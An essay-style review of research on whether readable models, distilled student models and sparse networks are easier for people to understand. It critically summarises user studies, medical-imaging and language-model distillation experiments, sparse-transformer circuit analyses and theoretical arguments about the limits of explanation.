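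All the models in these experiments were linear regressions, including the ones with hidden coefficients. None was a distilled student. The visible coefficients showed how the model actually made its predictions, whereas a surrogate may not show how the original model makes its predictions.

The results still suggest how a bank could present its tree. Staff could assess an application before they see the model's answer, and the screen could hide the rules until someone asks for them.

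### Tables, trees and rules

The bank can also write the same model in different ways. Its tree becomes a decision table if each path gets a row:

| Missed a payment in the past year? | Savings above 5,000? | Income above 20,000? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Any | Approve |
| Yes | No | Any | Refuse |
| No | Any | Yes | Approve |
| No | Any | No | Refuse |

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which people solved problems using tables, trees and rules. People were most accurate, fastest and most confident with tables, and also found them the easiest to use. This advantage may depend on the model being small, because a table that lists every combination of ten yes-or-no features needs 1,024 rows.

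*What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) argues that a tree's overall size is too crude a measure of its comprehensibility. In its survey, 69 people answered questions about various trees, and the depth they had to reach to find the answer mattered most. This supports Lipton's suggestion to measure the work needed for one prediction separately from the model's total size.

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) tested 47 students on rule lists and on decision sets, in which each rule applies independently. The students described the behaviour of decision sets faster and more accurately than that of rule lists, according to *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

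Lage and colleagues then studied what makes a decision set hard to use. They invented aliens with strange tastes in food and reactions to medicine, so nobody could answer from experience. Participants saw a set of rules and an alien's circumstances, and did three tasks. They chose a food or drug that fitted the rules, checked whether a suggested one did, and decided whether the answer would change if one circumstance were different.

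The researchers lengthened the decision sets from two to ten lines, made each line's output longer, repeated conditions, or introduced new concepts. A concept here is a name for a combination of conditions, which the rules can then use as a shorthand. These were the effects on the time people took to reach a correct answer:

| Change to the decision set | Medical version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
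| One more line | 1.2 seconds longer | 1.0 second longer |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 seconds longer | 1.6 seconds longer |
| One more concept | 6.0 seconds longer | 5.9 seconds longer |
| One more repetition of a condition | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The effects of length were statistically significant in only one of the two versions, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which. The effect of concepts was clear in both. Adding a new concept slowed people down as much as adding five or six lines. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination in full instead of naming it and defining it separately. A structural measure that counts only rules would not capture these differences.

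The finding is a reason for caution about student models such as ConceptDistil, which explain decisions through concepts, but it doesn't rule them out. The concepts in the alien experiments were new to everyone, whereas fraud analysts already know what a mismatched delivery address is. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether familiar concepts are easier.

None of these changes significantly affected how often people were right. The researchers had told them to put accuracy before speed, so they may have handled harder rules by taking more time. But people took 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a different circumstance would change the answer than to choose a food or drug, and they made more mistakes. A rejected applicant who wants to know whether higher savings would have helped is asking this harder kind of question.

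The most worrying result for anyone who hopes to explain a model to laypeople is how many participants Lage and colleagues excluded. They recruited 900 people and gave them a tutorial, then excluded anyone who failed to answer all three practice questions correctly in two attempts, which left 367 people in the analysis. The researchers think laypeople found the tasks hard because the tasks were designed for expert users. The time differences therefore describe people who could already work with logical rules, which most of the volunteers couldn't do, at least after so little training.

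### Explanations that leave too much out

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested how far explanations can be shortened. In doing so, they showed laypeople simple models distilled from a music recommender. The recommender first found artists popular with listeners who had similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by features such as loudness and tempo.

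The researchers trained two student models, a single decision tree and a tree with only one question, on the predictions of the 100 trees. They then gave 17 people without a background in computer science up to eight recommended songs each, with printed explanations, and asked them why the system had chosen each song.

The explanations varied in two ways. Soundness was how truthfully they described the system, which is close to what faithfulness means for a surrogate. Completeness was how much of the system they covered, for example whether they included a diagram of the whole process. Each person received one of four combinations:

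| Explanation of each song | Other information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of the 100 real trees | Most | Three of the four best scores for understanding |
| The one-question student | Most | Second-best average score, but the least trust |
| The single-tree student | Some | Mostly low scores |
| A sample of the 100 real trees | Least | Some of the worst scores |

Only the first two rows allow a fair comparison between teacher and student, because those groups received equally complete information. People who saw the real trees understood the system better and trusted the explanations more. One person with the one-question student couldn't see why the explanation only mentioned loudness, and she was right to be suspicious, since the recommender did use other features. But the one-question group rated the benefits of the explanations relative to the effort most favourably, so a very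 simple student may still attract readers who would ignore a better one.

The single tree was the student closest to what supporters of distillation recommend, and the researchers had expected its group to do best. The group's poor result is hard to interpret because it also received less information about the rest of the system. People also lost points for saying that the recommender followed a single path through a tree, which is roughly what their explanation showed them. They had understood the student but mistaken it for the teacher, which is a risk with any surrogate.

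With four or five people in each group, the study can only suggest what larger experiments should test. But all 17 participants assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though a sheet in front of them listed everything it used. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) address the same habit of inferring things that an explanation never states. They propose pairing explanations so that each one covers what the other leaves out. For example, an applicant who received her path through the bank's tree might also need to be told that the tree never considers her age or her job.

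No published experiment appears to have shown laypeople a distilled student side by side with its teacher, though a recent one could easily have gone unnoticed. Kulesza and colleagues came close, but each of their participants saw only one or the other. Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students also saw only one or the other, and the researchers had built some of the explanations to mislead. A direct test would show people the network's decisions together with the tree and count how often they recognise that the tree's explanation doesn't fit those decisions.

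### Feeling informed and deciding well

Asking people whether they understand a model is much easier than testing whether they do. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questionnaire items from many medical studies, including "I understand what the system is thinking". A doctor who agrees with this statement may be wrong, and nothing in the questionnaire would show it.

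The apartment-price experiments show that such answers may predict little. In the first, people who saw the two-feature sum rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people with the hidden eight-feature model. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, and the difference in confidence wasn't significant when the researchers repeated the experiment. In Bell and colleagues' studies, people found readable models more confusing than black boxes but predicted both about equally well.

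*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports opinions on explanations of loan decisions. Twelve participants found rules useful and easy to understand, eight found lists of important features helpful, and eleven liked comparisons with similar applications. However, one person wrote that the explanation made the decision easy but left them unsure whether it was reliable. An explanation that makes decisions feel easy could do harm if the model is wrong.

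Some experiments suggest that explanations can make people too willing to accept a model's advice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. People who received an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong. Bussone and colleagues found something similar with systems that advise on medical decisions. According to Lage and colleagues' summary of that study, very detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the system too much, while short explanations or none avoided this but reduced trust.

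Explanations can still improve decisions by leading people to accept more of a model's recommendations. Suppose a model gives a bank's staff 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and explanations raise the share that staff accept from 80% to 90%, whether or not the recommendation is right. Staff then accept nine more correct recommendations and one more wrong one. The bank gains if the model is usually better than its staff. But it could gain as much by telling staff to follow the model, so the explanations haven't helped them judge individual cases.

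People may catch a model's mistakes more easily when its errors follow a pattern than when its rules are visible. In a smaller experiment in the same review, 25 participants learned a system's behaviour better when it had fewer irrelevant features, its errors were less random and the boundary between its answers was simpler. This could favour a small tree. If one of its branches is too strict with self-employed applicants, staff who see enough of them may learn to check that branch. People in the apartment experiments had little chance to learn this way, because the strange apartments came near the end and nobody found out what they were worth.

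Newer studies don't settle how much simple models help. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard for explaining a decision tree to healthcare workers and students. Only five of its ten participants provided usable results, far too few to show which works better. The researchers added the same kinds of explanation to the decision tree that people use for black-box models, such as SHAP and what-if questions, which suggests that even a model considered interpretable may need further explanation.

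Other recent work tests understanding better. *VisionLogic* (2025) asks people to predict an image model's answers, tells them to ignore what they think is correct, and includes a control group that sees no explanations. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) asks people to choose the best of several image models, using pictures for which the right choice requires understanding the explanations. Either method would suit an experiment on distilled trees.

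### Readers with technical training

People who build models also misread explanations, despite their training. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. They studied SHAP and a program for building readable additive models like those Tan and colleagues used to audit risk scores. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' summary, the data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

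Technical readers have also found serious faults by reading models. Lage and colleagues recount how Caruana and colleagues (2015) inspected a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and found that it linked asthma to lower risk. Hospitals had given patients with asthma more aggressive treatment, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care might have sent its most vulnerable patients home.

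Caruana and colleagues were looking for faults and knew enough medicine to recognise one. The apartment hunters who overlooked the extra bathrooms had a different task and little time. This difference in purpose may explain much of the apparent conflict between the two results. It suggests that a bank would benefit more from paying someone to search its readable tree for bad rules than from showing the tree to every loan officer alongside every decision.

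## Whether smaller neural networks are easier to explain

Engineers who distil a model today usually want a smaller neural network that costs less to run, and some introductions to distillation say that it will also be easier to explain. Bergmann, in *What is knowledge distillation?*, an article on IBM's website, calls smaller models "fundamentally more explainable", because the contributions of different parts of a network are hard to interpret when it has hundreds of billions of parameters. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, describes distilled models in an online catalogue as "often more interpretable". It gives the example of a large diagnostic model that engineers compress to run in clinics with few resources, and expects the compression to make the model's decisions more transparent to health professionals.

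Neither cites a study for the claim. The nearest reference in Bergmann's article is a paper on predicting how drugs bind to their targets, but it supports the next sentence, which is about insights in medicine and molecular discovery.

The claim could mean three different things:

- A person can read the network and follow its calculations.
- The network can write explanations of its answers.
- Researchers can analyse the network's internals and find out what its parts do.

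Distillation does little to help a person read a network. A student with 220 million parameters is 59 times smaller than its 13-billion-parameter teacher, but it is still far too big for anyone to follow. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about seven years to work through the student and 412 years to work through the teacher.

### A medical network with five layers

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Knowledge Distillation-Based Approach to Enhance Transparency of Classifier Models*, tried to make a network that people could follow one layer at a time. Their teacher was DenseNet121, a standard image network with 121 layers, and their student had five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across an image and records how strongly each one responds at each position. The record for one filter is called a feature map. There are too many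 maps to look at individually, so Jiang and colleagues average them:

$$A(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} F_k(i,j)$$

Here $F_k(i,j)$ is the response of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $N$ is the number of filters in the layer. A doctor would see five pictures, one per layer, whose colours show where the average response is strong.

The researchers trained six students for each of three medical problems, varying the temperature and the weight given to the true labels:

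| Images | Test images | Teacher's accuracy | Best student | Worst student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | 1,311 | 98.77% | 97.48% | 95.72% |
| Eye disease | 1,264 | 98.37% | 93.51% | 86.80% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 6,798 | 99.38% | 99.46% | 99.06% |

On Alzheimer's disease, the best student outperformed its teacher by only about five images. That data set mixes original scans with rotated and cropped copies, and the random split may have put near-copies of training images in the test set. On eye disease, the simpler network scored almost five points lower than its teacher. For brain tumours, the paper's text gives the teacher's accuracy as 96.76%, which would put the best student ahead. Choosing the best of six students by test results also makes the students look a little better than they are.

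It is unclear how much distillation contributed, because the paper doesn't compare the student with a five-layer network trained without a teacher. The paper's formula for the distillation loss compares the teacher's output with the true labels and leaves out the student's output. Unless the formula is a misprint, the student learned only from the true labels.

If a hospital kept the teacher and used the student to explain it, the student's fidelity, meaning how often the two networks agree, would matter too. Jiang and colleagues don't report fidelity, but for eye disease we can calculate from the networks' accuracies that it is between 91.9% and 95.1%. The networks disagree on at least 4.9% of images, the difference between their accuracies, and on at most 8.1%, which would happen if they never made a mistake on the same image.

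The averaged maps are easy to look at but hard to interpret, because they show where a layer is active but not whether the activity counts for or against a tumour. Suppose one filter responds to tumour tissue and another to healthy tissue. Responses of 0.8 and 0.2 at some spot average 0.5, and so do responses of 0.2 and 0.8. In the brain scans, the early layers responded to outlines and the fourth to regions related to the diagnosis. The fifth and last layer responded to most of the area, including the tumour. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to pooling, a step that shrinks each map by keeping only the strongest response in each small patch, so a small spot can end up covering a large part of the picture. They expect clinicians to concentrate on the last layer.

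They compared their maps with Grad-CAM and SHAP explanations of the teacher, using a score they call fidelity. This score is the model's confidence in the original class after the image is deliberately altered, divided by its confidence before. It does not measure agreement with a teacher's answers. The averaged maps did not have the best average score on any of the three problems.

The clearest benefit was speed. A SHAP explanation took about 68 seconds for the teacher and 16 for the student, and Grad-CAM's time fell from about 0.95 seconds to 0.2. Faster explanations are useful for a hospital with thousands of scans, but they aren't any easier to understand. The student has far fewer layers than its teacher, but by the researchers' count it still needs 233 million arithmetic operations, 41% of the teacher's total.

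Jiang and colleagues conclude that the maps let clinicians understand how the model decides, but they report no test with clinicians. They could have shown clinicians the five pictures and asked them to predict the diagnosis.

### Students that write their own explanations

A language model can explain its answers in words that a doctor or a loan applicant can read without knowing anything about filters. *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) studied how different distillation methods affect the explanations that student models write. The teacher was Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and the students were two sizes of T5, an older model, with 220 million and 770 million parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions that need common sense, each with five options, using 9,741 questions for training and 1,221 for testing.

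For every training question, the teacher received the correct answer and wrote an explanation of it. In one version of the data, it then criticised its explanation and wrote a revised one. The researchers trained the students in three ways:

- **Multitask training:** a label in the prompt tells the student either to answer the question or to explain the answer, and it learns both tasks.
- **Counterfactual training:** the student learns to answer and explain correctly when it sees only the question. It also learns to answer wrongly when the question comes with an explanation that supports a wrong answer.
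- **Combined training:** the student learns all of these tasks.

Counterfactual training aims to make the student's answer depend on the explanation. If asked only where people keep milk, the student should answer "fridge". If the prompt adds that milk belongs with other dry goods, it should answer "cupboard".

The researchers recruited 117 people online, mostly in the UK. Each person rated 12 explanations, three from each type of student, on a five-point scale for five qualities, which gave 7,020 ratings. The qualities were plausibility, understandability, completeness, satisfaction and contrastiveness, which means how well the explanation shows why the student chose this answer over the others. In the table, accuracy is in percentage points above the counterfactual student of the same size, and quality is the average of the five ratings:

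| Training | Teacher's explanations | Accuracy, 220 million | Accuracy, 770 million | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Original | baseline | baseline | 4.04 |
| Multitask | Original | +12.7 | +6.2 | +0.14 |
| Combined | Original | +7.9 | +6.5 | +0.11 |
| Combined | Revised | +10.3 | +4.3 | +0.28 |

People gave the highest ratings to the students trained on revised explanations, 0.284 points above the baseline. Part of that gain came from the training method, since the gain was 0.175 over students that had the same combined training but the original explanations. Revision also lowered the larger student's accuracy by 2.2 percentage points but made no significant difference to the smaller student's accuracy.

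The improvement was mainly in completeness and contrastiveness. For contrastiveness, a randomly chosen rating of the revised student would be higher than one of the counterfactual student about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The students' ratings did not differ significantly in understandability (p = 0.148), which non-technical readers probably need most. The raters' backgrounds affected the ratings more than the students' training did. Other things being equal, participants in the United States gave ratings 0.54 points lower than those in the UK, almost twice the largest difference between students.

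None of this shows that small models explain themselves better than large ones. Hendriks and colleagues compared the ratings by training method but not by the size of the student. Nobody rated the teacher's explanations, so we don't know how the students' explanations compare with them.

Participants also saw explanations only for questions the student had answered correctly. This kept the quality of the explanation separate from the correctness of the answer, but left out the cases where explanations could do the most harm. A fluent argument for a wrong answer might persuade a reader who would otherwise have noticed the mistake.

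The ratings also don't measure faithfulness, because a person who reads an explanation can't see how the student reached its answer. The training method gives some reason to doubt that the explanations are faithful. The teacher already had the correct answer when it wrote its explanations, so they justify that answer without showing how the teacher would have found it. A multitask student learns to answer and to explain as two separate tasks. It could choose "fridge" because "milk" and "fridge" often occur together, and still write a sensible paragraph about bacteria when asked to explain.

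Counterfactual training does more to connect the answer with the explanation. According to Hendriks and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that it made students more faithful and consistent, but relied on a language model to judge this. In the new study, the counterfactual students were the least accurate and had the lowest quality ratings. Both results can be true, because an explanation can be faithful but badly written. They suggest that if a company chose a student by asking people which explanations they liked, it could pick one whose answers depend less on the reasons it gives. A better test would be to change the explanation and check whether the student's answer changes with it.

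### Fewer connections instead of a smaller network

Most neural networks are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero, so each unit, or neuron, exchanges information with many others. Researchers who analyse the internals of dense networks have difficulty interpreting the neurons because they respond to mixtures of things that match no human concept. One proposed reason is superposition, the idea that a dense network approximates a much larger network in which every concept has its own neuron. If that is right, distilling a dense network into a smaller dense one could make its neurons harder to interpret, because the remaining concepts would have fewer neurons to share.

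In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by removing connections. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next piece of text in Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

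The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers and looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each one. To test whether a part was needed, they froze it at its average value, so that it no longer carried any information about the specific text. On average, circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than in dense networks that predicted code equally well. The circuits were also necessary, since performance on a task collapsed when the researchers froze its circuit and left the rest of the network running. This is better evidence of faithfulness than matching answers, because it tests the parts of the network that produce the answers.

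One task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. The network relies mainly on two neurons to do this. One responds to any opening quotation mark, and the other gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the place where the text ends. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, about as many parts as a small decision tree.

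In another task, the network had to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. The researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists. If each opening bracket counts as 1, a nested list with two brackets in 40 pieces of text has an average of 0.05, lower than the 0.1 of a simple list with one bracket in ten. When they tried longer lists, the network made the mistake they expected, and so did dense networks of similar ability. Predicting an error before anyone has seen it is good evidence that they understood the circuit.

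Sparsity makes networks much less capable. For a network of a given total size, removing more connections made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues describe sparse networks as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also have trouble keeping the circuits simple in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

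Their experiments with size are the most direct evidence against the claim that smaller networks are easier to explain. When they made the network larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and its circuits became smaller. The same number of connections was spread over more neurons, so each neuron had fewer. Even if size is measured by the number of nonzero weights, the circuits became simpler without the network getting any smaller.

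Circuit size is a structural measure of simplicity, and Gao and colleagues accept that it is only a proxy. To check that the circuits made sense, they chose three that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. The explanations are useful to a technical audience, but a diagram of attention heads would not help an applicant who has been refused a loan.

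### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people could understand single weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, ran the network on a collection of texts, and noted where its predictions changed most. They then used a language model to generate short rules from those passages for when the weight matters. For one weight, the affected words tended to relate to speech, such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

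To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and measured how much the network's loss rose. They then put the weight back only where the rule applied. The share of the damage that this repaired is the recovery. Putting the weight back only where the rule did not apply gives a second share, the inverse, which should be small. The rule's score is

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

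Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If the weight is restored only where the rule applies, the loss is 0.001 above normal, so the recovery is 0.9. If it is restored only where the rule doesn't apply, the loss is 0.008 above normal, so the recovery is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. Without that limit, the rule "always" would get a perfect score for any weight.

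Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted a weight as interpretable only if its rule kept working on ten further samples of text that the language model hadn't seen. They tested nonzero weights from four networks:

| Network | Type | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Model trained on simple stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Same design, same stories | Dense | 1.5% |
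| Pythia-70m | Dense | 0.4% |

Pythia-70m has about 70 million parameters, more than a thousand times fewer than the networks Bergmann had in mind, yet almost none of its weights passed the interpretability test. The two story models are a fairer comparison because they have the same design and differ in sparsity. The sparse one had more than six times the other's share of interpretable weights.

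However, single weights may be the wrong thing to study in a dense network, whose concepts could be spread over many weights. Other methods might explain Pythia-70m better. A rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Even in the best network, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The study doesn't compare dense networks of different sizes, so it can't show whether shrinking one makes it a little easier to explain, makes it harder or has no effect. Researchers could test this by running the same analysis on a dense teacher and a smaller student distilled from it.

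Small networks do have a practical advantage. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had to rerun the network for every weight they removed, and the language model generated up to 100 rules for each one. This is feasible for a network with tens of thousands of nonzero weights, but not for one with hundreds of billions.

Sparse networks might also help to explain existing dense ones. In preliminary work, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside a dense one and added "bridges", which translate the internal values of one network into those of the other at each layer. They ran part of a calculation in one network and the rest in the other, and trained the sparse network so that the final output stayed close to the dense network's. The sparse network therefore has to match the dense network's intermediate steps as well as its answers, whereas an ordinary student only has to match its teacher's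 answers. The resulting explanation could still be wrong if a bridge failed to distinguish two features that always went together in the training data, such as postcode and income.

### Whether explanations must get worse as models grow

There is also a theoretical argument for small models. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, describes an explanation as lossy compression, like a photograph saved in a smaller file that leaves out some detail. People can take in only so much information, so an explanation of a larger model has to leave more out.

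A page of text takes up about 3,000 bytes. At two bytes per parameter, a student model with 220 million parameters takes up 440 million bytes, about 147,000 times as much as the page. Its 13-billion-parameter teacher takes up almost nine million times as much as the page. The teacher is 59 times as large as the student, but a page about the student still leaves out more than 99.999% of it. If leaving things out made explanation impossible, neither model could be explained.

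Sarkar cites Kulesza and colleagues' music experiment to show that too much information overwhelms people. The experiment only weakly supports this, because the people given the most complete explanations of the real trees had most of the best scores for understanding. The apartment-price experiments support his argument better, because seeing the model's coefficients seemed to distract people from its mistakes.

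In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) states the argument mathematically. He measures the complexity of a model $f$ by its Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same output as the model for every input. An explanation $g$ is a simpler function that approximates the model. Rao proves that if $K(g)$ is clearly smaller than $K(f)$, the two functions must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(g)$ could not be smaller than $K(f)$.

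The theorem is correct, but it implies little about the number of parameters. A network with a billion weights that has learned to refuse every applicant who missed a payment has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, and one sentence explains it exactly. Sarkar himself mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could perform as well if trained alone. The theorem also guarantees only one difference, which might concern an applicant who could never exist, such as one of the pregnant men in Vidal and colleagues' exact trees.

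Rao makes a stronger claim about models whose yes-or-no answers are completely random, which is that almost any shorter explanation is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. His proof supports this only for explanations up to about 18% as long as a full list of the answers. But a network that has learned something useful is not random, because it has found patterns, which make a short description possible.

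The best reply to the compression argument is that an explanation rarely has to cover the whole model. Rao makes a version of this point about single cases. Suppose a bank's network scores applicants using ten features, with the score and features all scaled from 0 to 1, and two applicants' scores never differ by more than the distance between their features. Rao's method divides each feature into 16 steps, and needs a grid of about 1.1 trillion boxes to describe the score to within 0.1 for every possible applicant. For applicants within 0.1 of one person, a single number describes the score to the same accuracy.

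But a single number can correctly predict the network's output without giving a reason for it. For example, "Applicants like you score about 0.3" doesn't tell an applicant why they got that score. Rao also claims that explanations stay short for larger neighbourhoods, but his proof leaves out the space needed to store a separate number for each part of the neighbourhood.

Gao and colleagues' circuits are a better example, because each one explains how the network produces one behaviour. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, regardless of what else the network can do. When the researchers enlarged the network without adding connections, the average circuit shrank. An explanation of one behaviour therefore doesn't have to become longer or less accurate as the model grows, at least for simple behaviours like these.

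Sarkar accepts much of this. Engineers can predict how water flows without following each molecule, and an employee can explain that she was late because her bus was cancelled, without describing her brain. He concludes that explanation may never catch up with complexity, but that this matters less than it seems.

A circuit that explains only one behaviour is more of a problem for a regulator than for an applicant who asks about one decision. To be sure that the network never uses postcode, the regulator has to rule it out for every applicant, and the circuit can't do that. Even in the sparse networks, some of the neurons that Gao and colleagues identified for one task also had roles outside it.
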